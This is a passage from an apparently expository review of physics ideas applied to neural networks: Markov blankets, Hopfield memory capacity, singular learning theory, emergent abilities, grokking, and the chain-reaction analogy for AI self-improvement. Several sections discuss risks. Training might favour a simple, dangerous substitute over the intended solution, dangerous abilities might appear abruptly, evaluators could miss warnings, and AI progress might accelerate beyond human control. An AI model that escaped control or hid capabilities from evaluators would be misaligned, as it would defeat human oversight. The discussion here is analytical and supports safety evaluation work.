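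In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested the steady-state condition on simulated chemical spots that grow, divide and die. He measured how much can be learned about a spot's surroundings from its inside, on a scale where 0 means nothing. Taking account of the flow of chemicals across the boundary should have lowered the figure from 0.075 to about zero, but it rose to 0.130. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, and knowing the difference between two quantities can make them dependent. Two dice are independent, but if we learn that the red one shows two more than the blue one, we can work out either number from the other. Taking account of the concentrations at the boundary instead lowered the figure only to 0.061.

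A thicker boundary did work. When Pearson controlled for a band about as wide as the spot's radius, almost no dependence remained between the spot and what lay beyond the band. But the same was true of discs he placed where there was no spot, and these needed a thinner band. A blanket of this kind exists around any patch of the chemical field, so it can't be what makes a spot resemble an organism. Pearson tested one deterministic model, whereas Friston assumes random noise, so the result doesn't refute the principle in general.

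Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. It rose before each division and fell afterwards, as one might expect of a living thing. But a much simpler measure, how far a spot differs from the average spot, rose and fell in nearly the same way, and the equations that move the chemicals contain no guess about the surroundings. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), a paper by Friston and colleagues, claims only that the inside of a thing will "look as if" it is inferring the outside. That claim is compatible with Pearson's spots, but it would also be compatible with a system that infers nothing.

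*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) says that critics of the free energy principle object mainly to its generality. Some researchers who use the principle's mathematics now claim less for it. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a theory of agency, uses Markov blankets to redescribe systems it has already identified as agents on other grounds, and denies that having a blanket makes something alive or an agent.

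## From magnetic materials to networks that remember

In the 1980s physicists used the theory of magnets to predict how many patterns a certain kind of artificial memory could hold, and simulations roughly matched the prediction. It worked because the memory and the magnets have the same energy function.

### Magnets and spin glasses

The atoms in a piece of iron act like tiny magnets. In 1920 the physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed a simple model of such a material, now named after his student Ernst Ising. Each atom *i* has a spin *s_i*, which is +1 if it points up and −1 if it points down. The energy is

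*E* = −Σ *J_ij* *s_i* *s_j*

where the sum runs over pairs of atoms and *J_ij* is the strength of the coupling between them. If *J_ij* is positive, the pair has less energy when its spins agree. When all the couplings are positive, only two states have the lowest energy, all up and all down. At low temperatures most spins in a piece of iron agree, and the iron is a magnet.

In a spin glass, such as copper with a little manganese in it, some couplings are positive and others negative, in no regular pattern. Suppose the energy is lower when spins A and B agree, when B and C agree, and when A and C differ. No arrangement meets all three conditions, and six of the eight arrangements share the lowest energy. With many atoms, such conflicts give the material a huge number of states it can settle into.

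### Hopfield's network

A computer normally finds a stored item by its address, whereas a person can recall a whole song from a few notes. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a network that recalls things more like a person does. Hopfield chose the couplings so that the network's resting states were the patterns he wanted to store. If the network starts near one of these patterns, it settles into that pattern.

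Each unit *s_i* in the network is +1 or −1, and the weight *w_ij* is the strength with which unit *j* acts on unit *i*. (Hopfield's own units were 1 and 0, which makes little difference.) At each step one unit adds up its input,

*h_i* = Σ*_j* *w_ij* *s_j*

and becomes +1 if the input is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the input is zero, the unit stays as it is. The energy is

*E* = −½ Σ*_i* Σ*_j* *w_ij* *s_i* *s_j*

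The ½ is there because the double sum counts every pair twice. This is the Ising energy with weights in place of couplings.

If the weights are symmetric (*w_ij* = *w_ji*) and no unit acts on itself, no update can raise this energy. The part of *E* that involves unit *i* is −*s_i h_i*. When the unit flips, its new value has the same sign as *h_i* and its old value had the opposite sign, so this part goes from |*h_i*| to −|*h_i*|. The rest of *E* doesn't change, so *E* falls by 2|*h_i*|. The network has only a finite number of states and can't return to one after its energy has fallen, so it must eventually stop changing.

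For example, let us store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) in a network of four units. The usual rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, sets a weight to 1 if the two units agree in the pattern and to −1 if they differ. In the stored pattern each of the six pairs then contributes −1 to the energy, so *E* is −6. If we flip the first unit, its three pairs contribute +1 instead, and *E* is 0. The first unit's input is now

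(1)(1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3

so it becomes +1 again at its next update, and the energy falls by 6, back to −6. If another unit updates first, it stays as it is, because two of its three inputs still push it the right way.

With two units flipped, the result can depend on the order of the updates. The network recovers the pattern from (−1, −1, −1, −1) if the first unit updates next, but if the third unit does, it ends in (−1, −1, 1, 1), which is the pattern with every sign reversed. The reversed pattern also has an energy of −6, so storing a pattern always stores its opposite.

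### What breaks without the hypotheses

The proof uses symmetry to combine the two terms for each pair of units. Suppose there are two units, the first copies the second, and the second becomes the opposite of the first. The weights are then 1 in one direction and −1 in the other. If the units start at (1, 1) and update in turn, beginning with the second, they go through (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), return to (1, 1), and repeat the cycle forever. No energy function could fall at every step, because it would have to return to its original value whenever the units return to (1, 1).

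The proof also requires the units to update one at a time, because *h_i* has to stay the same while unit *i* flips. Two units that copy each other, with a symmetric weight of 1, will swap values forever if they start at (1, −1) and update together. *Beyond the Maximum Storage Capacity Limit in Hopfield Recurrent Neural Networks* therefore allows for networks that end in a cycle instead of a steady state.

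Real neurons violate the symmetry condition, because one neuron can act on another that doesn't act back, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a brain. Hopfield tried a network with one-way connections and found that it made more errors but still had stable states. In this case, a conclusion held even though one of its assumptions didn't. *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (Hopfield, 1984) replaced the two-valued units with ones that respond by degrees, as neurons do, and the network behaved in much the same way. Biologists also use the model for things other than brains. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) surveys its use in studying how cells develop into different types and how molecules assemble themselves.

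### How many patterns fit

To store several patterns, we add up the weights that Hebb's rule gives for each of them and divide by the number of units, *N*, which only sets the scale. When the network is in one of the patterns, that pattern pushes every unit the right way with an input close to 1. The other patterns add a random input, which for *P* random patterns has a standard deviation of about √(*P*/*N*). If *P*/*N* is 0.138, this is 0.37, and the random part outweighs the correct part for about one unit in 280, so those units flip. Their errors then disturb the input to all the other units, and it is hard to work out whether the errors stop or spread.

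Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky solved this problem in 1985 with methods that physicists had developed for spin glasses. In a spin glass the couplings are random but fixed, and a physicist wants the average of ln *Z* over all the ways they could have turned out, where *Z* is the sum in the Boltzmann distribution. That average is hard to calculate directly. The *replica method* starts from the fact that

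ln *Z* = (*Z^r* − 1)/*r* in the limit where *r* goes to 0

When *r* is a whole number, *Z^r* describes *r* copies of the system, and its average is much easier to find. Physicists work out a formula for whole-number values of *r* and then let *r* go to 0, without a proof that this step is valid.

In Hopfield's network, the stored patterns take the role of the random couplings. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky studied the network in the *infinite-size limit*, in which the number of parts of a system grows without bound. Here *P* and *N* both grow while the ratio *P*/*N* stays the same. They found that the network can retrieve patterns up to a ratio of about 0.138. Just below this ratio, about 1.6% of the units in a retrieved pattern are wrong. Just above it, memory fails abruptly because no resting state remains close to a stored pattern.

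By this calculation, a network of 1,000 units should hold about 138 patterns. Hopfield had estimated about 0.15 patterns per unit from simulations with as few as 30 units, and later simulations with up to a few thousand units put the threshold between 0.14 and 0.15. The agreement is good but not perfect. A finite network has no sharp threshold, and the calculation treated all the copies as interchangeable, which isn't quite right at low temperatures. Mathematicians have proved less than the calculation predicts. Charles Newman showed in 1988 that stored patterns have resting states near them up to a ratio of at least 0.056 patterns per unit.

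The figure also depends on what counts as remembering. If most patterns must be recalled without any errors, only about *N*/(2 ln *N*) fit. That is 72 for 1,000 units and about 36,000 for a million, compared with 138,000 if recall only has to be nearly perfect. As the network grows, the number of perfect memories per unit shrinks towards zero, while the number of nearly perfect ones doesn't. Both results hold in the limit of infinite size and assume random, unrelated patterns. Photographs of faces resemble one another, so they interfere more and fewer of them fit.

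The theory of magnets worked here because somebody had built the network to follow the equations. The proof requires only an "energy" that can be calculated from the weights and the state of the units, so it doesn't matter that this energy isn't measured in joules.

### Boltzmann machines and the Nobel Prize

In the mid-1980s David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski developed the Boltzmann machine, a Hopfield network with random updates. Each unit usually takes the value that gives the network lower energy, but sometimes takes the other. The probabilities are set so that the network's states eventually follow the Boltzmann distribution. This lets the network generate new patterns as well as recover stored ones.

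The same distribution yields a learning rule. With the temperature set to 1, the log probability of a state is the sum of *w_ij s_i s_j* over all pairs, minus ln *Z*. Its slope with respect to one weight is

*s_i* *s_j* − ⟨*s_i* *s_j*⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the average when the network runs freely. If two units agree in 90% of the training examples but in only 60% of the states the network produces, the average slope is 0.8 − 0.2, so training should raise the weight between them. Hidden units, which don't appear in the examples, let the network learn more complicated patterns. But it takes many updates to estimate the free-running average, which made the original machines very slow to train.

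Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and some physicists objected that the work was computer science. *Is AI Physical?* calls the choice divisive and notes that it departed somewhat from a tradition of rewarding work that helps people discover new physics. *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes* supports the choice. It credits physicists who knew spin glasses with new theories of learning, and with being the first to notice "double descent", in which a network's errors on new data fall, rise and fall again as the network grows. The prize committee had to decide whether the work counts as physics, but the mathematics applies to Hopfield's network either way.

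The physics of Hopfield's network applies less directly to the systems people use now. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that one update of a modern version of the network has the same formula as attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different words. But a language model applies many such steps with different weights, along with other operations, so we can't infer that the whole model lowers some energy as it runs. *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes* likens hallucination to a fault of Hopfield's network, which can settle into a blend of several stored patterns that was never itself stored. This comparison remains loose unless someone finds resting states in a language model that correspond to its false statements.

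### Learning as cooling

Singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing more than twenty years ago, applies free energy to learning, with a network's parameters in place of the spins.

The theory is mainly about Bayesian learning, which gives every set of parameters *w* a probability instead of selecting one set. It starts with a prior probability φ(*w*) and, after *n* examples, multiplies it by *e*^(−*nℓ_n*(*w*)), where *ℓ_n*(*w*) is the average loss on the examples. The loss, as before, is the negative log of the probability given to the right answer. Scaling the results so that they total 1 gives the posterior. It has the form of a Boltzmann distribution in which the loss is the energy and *n* replaces 1/*kT*, so adding data is like cooling the system. *A correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) uses this match to define a "learning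 capacity", the counterpart of a material's heat capacity.

For a region *U* of possible parameters, let *Z_n*(*U*) be the integral of φ(*w*)*e*^(−*nℓ_n*(*w*)) over the region. Its free energy is −ln *Z_n*(*U*), and the lower this is, the more probable the region. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give the central formula for a region around a minimum *u* of the expected loss:

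−ln *Z_n*(*U*) = *nℓ_n*(*u*) + λ(*u*) ln *n* + terms of order ln ln *n*

The number λ(*u*) is the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity. Suppose a model has a single parameter *w*, and its loss exceeds the minimum by *w*². The integral of *e*^(−*nw*²) is √(π/*n*), and minus its logarithm is ½ ln *n* plus a constant, so λ is ½. If the loss exceeds its minimum by *w*⁴ instead, it is flatter near the minimum, the integral is proportional to *n*^(−1/4), and λ is ¼. In classical statistics, a model with *d* parameters has a λ of *d*/2. Neural networks usually have a smaller λ, because many changes to their parameters don't affect what they do. For example, if a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, only the product *ab* matters. Such models are called singular.

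The formula implies that Bayesian learning can favor a worse but simpler solution for a while. If solution A's average loss is 0.01 higher than solution B's, but its λ is 10 lower, A is more probable as long as 10 ln *n* is greater than 0.01*n*, which is true up to about 9,100 examples. With more examples, B is more probable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about the case where B is what the designers intended and A is a simple, dangerous substitute. Even perfect training data might then not be enough to produce B.

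### The evidence, and Vaintrob's objection

The formula requires Bayesian learning, some technical conditions on the loss, and a number of examples that grows without bound while the network stays the same size. Engineers instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient for each step from a random sample of the data. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable parameters under the posterior.

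They reply that the theory has still been a useful guide in experiments. Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, points to a small network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions. Researchers estimated λ for its solutions and found evidence that the preferred solution changes as the amount of data grows, as in the example above. Carroll describes work from 2024 in which he and his colleagues found that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, developed in distinct stages. They could detect these stages from the shape of the loss around the current parameters, without looking at what the network was doing.

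To estimate λ, researchers let the parameters move randomly near their trained values and measure how much the average loss rises. They then multiply the rise by *n* (or a chosen substitute), which correctly gives ½ for the *w*² valley and ¼ for the *w*⁴ valley. But this procedure returns a number for a valley of any shape, so a useful measurement doesn't show that the formula holds.

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob makes a similar complaint in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts the theorem, admires the experiments, and has used the same estimate in his own work. But he objects to attributing the experiments' results to a limit that real networks don't reach. He would prefer to call the measured quantities by their names in physics, such as heat capacity, which don't presuppose the limit.

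One reason he gives is that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee the formula grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. Networks have billions of parameters, and even 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, far more than the number of words people have ever written. Vaintrob concedes that worst cases often don't arise in practice.

His other reason is that the flatness must be exact. Suppose the excess loss isn't *w*⁴ but *w*⁴ + 0.001*w*². Close enough to the minimum the second term is larger, so in the limit λ is ½ and not ¼. Ignoring the random variation between samples, the estimate of λ would be:

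| Number of examples | Estimated λ |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.49 |

With 10,000 examples, the idealised *w*⁴ valley gives nearly the right answer, even though the theorem applied to the true loss gives ½. So a singular model can be a good approximation at realistic sizes. But this only works if there is a wide gap between the large effects and the small ones, and Vaintrob doubts that real networks have one.

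Vaintrob's main example is a large table of weights that a network approximates by the product of two smaller tables. The *singular values* of a table measure how strongly it acts in different directions, and the formula gives something new when some of them are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks, most singular values instead fall off gradually, roughly as *i*^(−0.4) for the *i*-th largest. The 100th and 101st are then both about 0.158, so there is no natural point at which to start treating the values as zero. Vaintrob reports that the formula gets even the free energy's growth rate wrong here, but he leaves out most of the mathematics. The example also treats part of a network as if it were learning alone.

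He also cites an analysis of networks that learn clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2. The analysis assumes many units rather than unlimited examples, and experiments confirmed its predictions. To a first approximation, each unit's weights are a random sample from the same distribution, and the free energy depends on that distribution rather than on the shape of a single valley. This result is stronger evidence because the network learned in a nearly Bayesian way and the formula still didn't describe it.

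*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* had already questioned the reliance on infinite data. With unlimited data, older theorems guarantee that many kinds of learner will do well on new cases, so that isn't what makes neural networks surprising. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied to a similar criticism that it partly faults the theory for not answering a question it wasn't meant to answer, and that people are free to extend the theory. Other defenders point out that physicists regularly use such formulas far from the limit in which they were proved, and that only experiments can show where they work. That is fair, and the capacity of Hopfield's network is an example. But Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky let the number of patterns and units grow together, whereas SLT holds the network fixed while the data grow, so the simulations that support their limit don't support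 the one SLT uses.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker's recent *Almost Bayesian* narrows the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning. It models the late stage of training as a fluid spreading through porous rock, and concludes that under reasonable settings plain SGD settles into something like the Bayesian posterior at a different temperature, adjusted for how easily training can reach each region. This holds only if SGD settles at all, and engineers usually train large language models with more elaborate methods than plain SGD. The result also doesn't address Vaintrob's objection, which is about Bayesian learning itself.

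Researchers could test Vaintrob's objection by estimating λ for one network at many values of *n*. If the formula describes that network, the estimate should level off. Vaintrob says that in the cases of interest it doesn't, even approximately, but he gives no measurements.

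## Phase transitions and sudden new abilities in language models

Memory in Hopfield's network fails abruptly at about 0.138 patterns per unit, which is a phase transition. Some people think language models also go through phase transitions, because larger models can sometimes do things that slightly smaller ones can't do at all. If they are right, dangerous abilities might arrive just as abruptly.

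### What physicists mean

Physicists describe a phase transition with two quantities. The *control parameter* is the one they vary, such as the temperature of a piece of iron. The *order parameter* is an average that distinguishes the phases, such as the iron's magnetisation, which falls to zero at about 770 °C and stays zero above that temperature. At the transition, the order parameter is a *non-analytic* function of the control parameter, meaning that its curve has a jump, a corner or some other feature that no power series can reproduce. The transition is first-order if the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils, and continuous if it changes without a jump, as in iron.

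Strictly speaking, a jump or corner in the curve appears only in the limit of infinite size. In a system with a finite number of parts, the Boltzmann distribution makes every average a finite sum of smooth terms divided by another such sum, so the curve is smooth.

For example, suppose *N* particles are always either all in state A or all in state B. Let the odds of B be *e*^(*Ng*) to 1, where *g* is the control parameter. The probability of B is then

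1 / (1 + *e*^(−*Ng*))

With 10 particles, *g* has to rise by 0.44 to take this probability from 10% to 90%. With 1,000 particles, it has to rise by only 0.0044, and in the limit of infinitely many particles the curve jumps at *g* = 0. If each particle's state is instead independent of the others, with odds of *e^g* to 1 in favor of B, the average share of particles in state B is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*g*)). Taking that share from 10% to 90% requires *g* to rise by 4.4, however many particles there are. Physicists call a change that stays gradual like this a *crossover*.

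Physicists can't tell a transition from a crossover by a steep curve at one size, so they use *finite-size scaling*. They measure the curve at several sizes and check whether it sharpens, whether certain curves for different sizes cross at the same value of the control parameter, and whether the fluctuations there keep growing with size. A gradual curve at one size doesn't rule out a transition either. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) studies randomly generated grammars, which change gradually in finite-size simulations but have a sharp transition in the scaling limit.

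### "More is different"

The physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" was about how large collections of particles come to follow laws of their own. Wei, Tay and colleagues borrowed the idea in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On their plots, performance stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance. They wrote that such a change is also known as a phase transition.

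One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected its design was the cause. But PaLM, a model of similar design with 540 billion parameters, did better than chance.

On the evidence of Wei and colleagues' work, the phase transition is only a loose comparison for sudden new abilities in language models. Their definition of an emergent ability doesn't mention a limit of infinite size. Their plots also use the model's scale as the control parameter, so there is no separate size to increase to check whether the jump sharpens. *Emergence* (2025), a review of emergence across the sciences, nevertheless describes the phase transition as more than a metaphor for language models and credits Wei and colleagues with making it rigorous.

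### The choice of metric

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, and a test counts it as correct only if every step is right. If the steps are independent and each is right with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong steps |
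|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

A model's accuracy per step can improve steadily while its test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. If each question takes ten independent steps that must all be right, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.5 has a 91% chance of getting none of 100 questions right.

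This explains one of the best-known jumps rather well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports accuracy on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these figures, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. That series has no sudden jump, because the largest gain comes with by far the largest increase in model size.

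Schaeffer and colleagues' model of this effect also fails the physicists' test for a transition. They assume that −ln *p* falls as a power of the number of parameters *M*:

−ln *p* = (*c*/*M*)*^a*

For an answer of ten steps, the right-hand side is ten times as large, which has the same effect as making the model smaller by a factor of 10^(1/*a*). On a plot with a logarithmic scale for model size, this moves the one-step curve to the right. Longer answers move the curve further but never make it steeper, so it is a crossover.

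Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 and related models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong symbols instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth improvements. When they used more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined the abilities labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% appeared under one of two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model's most probable option is correct. These are also among the most common BIG-Bench metrics, which makes the 92% less striking. They also made ordinary image networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by inventing a harsh enough metric.

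The harsh metric can still be the right one. A program with one bad line may not run at all, so someone who wants a working program needs the whole answer to be correct. In that case the jump in usefulness is real, although no phase transition causes it.

### Jumps that survive a smooth metric

Wei and colleagues had already considered in 2022 whether the metric explained the jumps. They found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among models that scored near chance. But they thought the metric was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on tests where the model only has to choose an option.

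Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied most directly to the metric objection. They trained more than 30 models on the same text and compared them by pre-training loss, their average loss when predicting the next piece of text. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the exam questions, the probability that the models gave to the correct option, a smooth metric, also stayed at chance until then.

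Du and colleagues also found a weakness in the Brier score, one of the smooth metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the options, so lower is better. With four options, a model that gives each one 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that puts 100% on a random option scores 1.5 on average. A model that is guessing can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without getting better at picking the right answer.

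So not every sudden improvement is an artefact of the metric. But Du and colleagues found a bend, after which performance climbs gradually. If the loss is the control parameter and the number of parameters is the size of the system, a phase transition should look sharper in larger models. Their results don't show this, since the points for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fall on the same curve.

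Chance differences between training runs can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small language models at each size, varying only the random numbers used in training. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of successes and one of failures, with few in between. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a smooth measure of error.

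As the models got larger, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common result switched abruptly. For example, if the chance of success rises from 40% to 60%, the most common result changes from failure to success. Developers usually train one large model of each size, so they may see a jump when the chance of success has changed only a little. Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters when they reset the last layer of a 500-million-parameter language model and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions.

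*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes another explanation, by Sheng Lu and colleagues, who attribute many apparently new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning. Improvement in one skill could therefore explain several apparent jumps.

### A transition derived from a model

Physicists can make a much stronger case about *grokking*, or delayed generalisation. A network that groks memorises its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly starts getting those right.

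Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a transition from the equations of a particular network. The network has to learn a rule that depends on a single direction *w*\* among its *d* inputs. If *x* is the list of inputs and *z* is its component along *w*\*, the correct output is

*z* − 0.3(*z*³ − 3*z*)

The network has one layer of *h* hidden units, each with its own list of weights *w*. Rubin and colleagues added random noise to every training step and trained until the statistics of the weights stopped changing. The weights then follow a Boltzmann distribution.

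Their order parameter is Φ = *w* · *w*\*, the overlap between a unit's weights and the direction that matters. A unit with a Φ near 0 has not picked out that direction, while one near 1 or −1 has. In the limit they studied, the probability of Φ is proportional to

*e*^(−*dS*(Φ))

where *S* is a function that doesn't grow with *d*. The number of inputs therefore plays the part of *N* in the example of the two states, and when *d* is large nearly every unit sits at a lowest point of *S*. The control parameter is

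*u* = *n*²*s* / (σ⁴*dh*)

where *n* is the number of training examples, σ² the strength of the noise, and *s* a number that sets the typical size of the output weights. As long as *u* is below about 30.2, the lowest point is at Φ = 0. At 30.2, two points near 1 and −1 become equally low, and some of the units move there.

Only some of the units move to align with *w*\*, because those that do reduce the network's error, which weakens the pull on the rest. Similarly, compressed vapour doesn't turn into water all at once, because the droplets relieve the pressure that formed them.

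The experiments began with 3,000 examples, 150 inputs, 700 hidden units and an *s* of 8/700. With these values, *u* reaches 30.2 when σ² is 0.18. Rubin and colleagues saw the network begin to learn the cubic part of the rule at that point, and the change sharpened as they scaled up the network and the data together.

This is a phase transition in the physicists' sense, but it isn't quite grokking, which usually means a sudden improvement during training. The transition appears when comparing networks that have already finished training, as the noise, the amount of data or the network's width changes. The main calculation also removes the difference between training examples and new ones, although separate experiments with limited data still showed the units aligning. Using this result to explain sudden improvement during training requires a further argument that training for longer is like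 having more data.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) goes further than this result. It lists training time among the factors that drive the transition and says the framework "extends naturally" to small language models, although the derivation covers two-layer networks. The extension may be right, but it needs its own derivation or test.

### A test with finite-size scaling

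In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for a phase transition in a small network of the type used in language models. The network learned addition on clocks with a prime number of hours, *p*. They treated *p* as the system's size and the fraction of all possible sums used in training as the control parameter. Their order parameter measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in its five strongest directions.

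They trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 primes and 10 fractions. The change sharpened as *p* grew, and the curves for different primes crossed near a fraction of 0.39. A formula that keeps growing with *p* fit the fluctuations between networks better than one that levels off. In a second, finer set of experiments with primes up to 397, the crossings were closer together and the first formula's advantage was larger.

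This is good evidence against a simple crossover, but it isn't proof. Bi and colleagues tested only one formula that levels off, and their second set covers just six primes. The crossings in that set were near 0.42 rather than 0.39, which would be a problem if the value keeps drifting as *p* grows, though neither set showed a significant drift. Bi and colleagues also kept the network the same size, so it might run out of capacity at much larger *p*. The kind of transition remains unclear because the largest primes showed one sign of a first-order transition but not the two separate groups of networks that it should produce.

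Other theories of grokking describe it as a continuous transition or as slow settling like that of a glassy material. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) measures bursts of change in the gradient and reports that their effective dimension rises from 0.90 to 1.20 during training. These theories use different order parameters, so one theory's success is weak evidence for or against the others.

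### What should count as emergence

Krakauer and colleagues object to comparing changes in language models to physical phase transitions at all. They point out that nobody has identified clear phases in a model's abilities, that "scale" stands for many changes at once, and that a jump in a score doesn't show that anything has reorganised inside the network. The second objection is the weakest, because physicists also study systems with several control parameters and can vary them together. The third is the strongest, because an ability can appear suddenly without any reorganisation. For example, adding the last line to an unfinished program may make it work without changing the rest of the code.

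Krakauer and colleagues also argue that researchers have misread Anderson. In physics, emergence means that a few large-scale variables can replace a detailed description, as pressure and density replace the positions of molecules in a fluid. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden. Their best candidates for it are therefore cases where researchers have looked inside the network. One network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello formed an internal picture of the board, but they consider even this evidence incomplete.

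Most AI researchers use the word less strictly than this. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys around 100 papers, and by Krakauer and colleagues' count, most of them equate emergence with a sudden appearance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is more careful. It requires a claim of emergence to specify a sequence of models and a measured quantity, and it separates jumps caused by the metric from finite-size transitions and from the formation of a new mechanism. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

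### Would there be a warning?

If someone showed that an ability appears through a phase transition, we could predict that the change would be sharper in larger systems. If the transition is continuous, fluctuations should also grow as it approaches, so repeated training runs would differ more and more, and this growing variation could serve as a warning. The numbers that describe how quantities grow near a continuous transition should also be the same in systems that differ in detail. According to *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026), which applies the renormalization group to grokking, in physics these numbers depend only on the dimension of space, the symmetry and the range of the interactions. But nobody has established what these three properties correspond to in a large language model, so we can't yet carry the numbers over from small networks.

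Even if new abilities did appear through phase transitions, dangerous ones would not have to arrive without warning. We know when water will boil, and Rubin and colleagues could calculate where their transition would occur. A first-order transition gives the worry some support, because the order parameter may barely move until it jumps. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid well below 0 °C and then freeze almost at once, although someone with a thermometer would know beforehand that it could freeze.

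Dismissing the worry is just as hasty. An article by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI suggested that work by Schaeffer and colleagues might end it. But the researchers say explicitly that they aren't claiming language models can't have emergent abilities, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the idea hadn't been refuted.

Whether evaluators get a warning depends largely on what they measure. Suppose a dangerous task takes ten steps, and they let each new model try it 100 times. If they count only complete successes, they will probably see none from a model that gets each step right half the time and about 60 from one that gets each step right 95% of the time. If they score each step, they will see the first model getting half of them right and have reason to worry about the next model. Scoring steps gives a warning only if evaluators know what the steps are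 and accuracy on each step starts to improve early. On Du and colleagues' exam questions, even the probability of the correct answer stayed at chance until the loss fell to 2.2.

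## Chain reactions, singularities and the growth of intelligence

Some people worry more about feedback than about abrupt new abilities. AI systems already help engineers build better AI systems, and if the better ones help even more, progress might accelerate beyond our control. People usually compare this to a nuclear chain reaction.

### Neutrons

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, two or three new neutrons fly out. Some escape, some are absorbed by nuclei that don't split, and the rest split more nuclei. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one.

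If *k* is 0.9, one neutron leads on average to 0.9 neutrons in the next generation, 0.81 in the one after, and so on. The total, including the first, is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth generation has 1.1⁵⁰ neutrons on average, or about 117, and the hundredth has nearly 14,000. The same events happen in both cases, only in slightly different proportions.

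Physicists can predict what a reactor will do because they can measure *k* and know what changes it. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. A few uranium nuclei always split by themselves, which gives the pile a steady source of neutrons. While *k* is below 1, the pile multiplies this source by 1/(1 − *k*), so one divided by the neutron count falls to zero as *k* approaches 1. The team plotted that number as the pile grew and predicted that the 57th layer would be enough to bring *k* to 1. They could also lower *k* by pushing in control rods, which absorb neutrons.

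*k* doesn't stay above 1 forever. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, but less than one kilogram of it split before the explosion drove the material apart and *k* fell below 1.

### Machines that design machines

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

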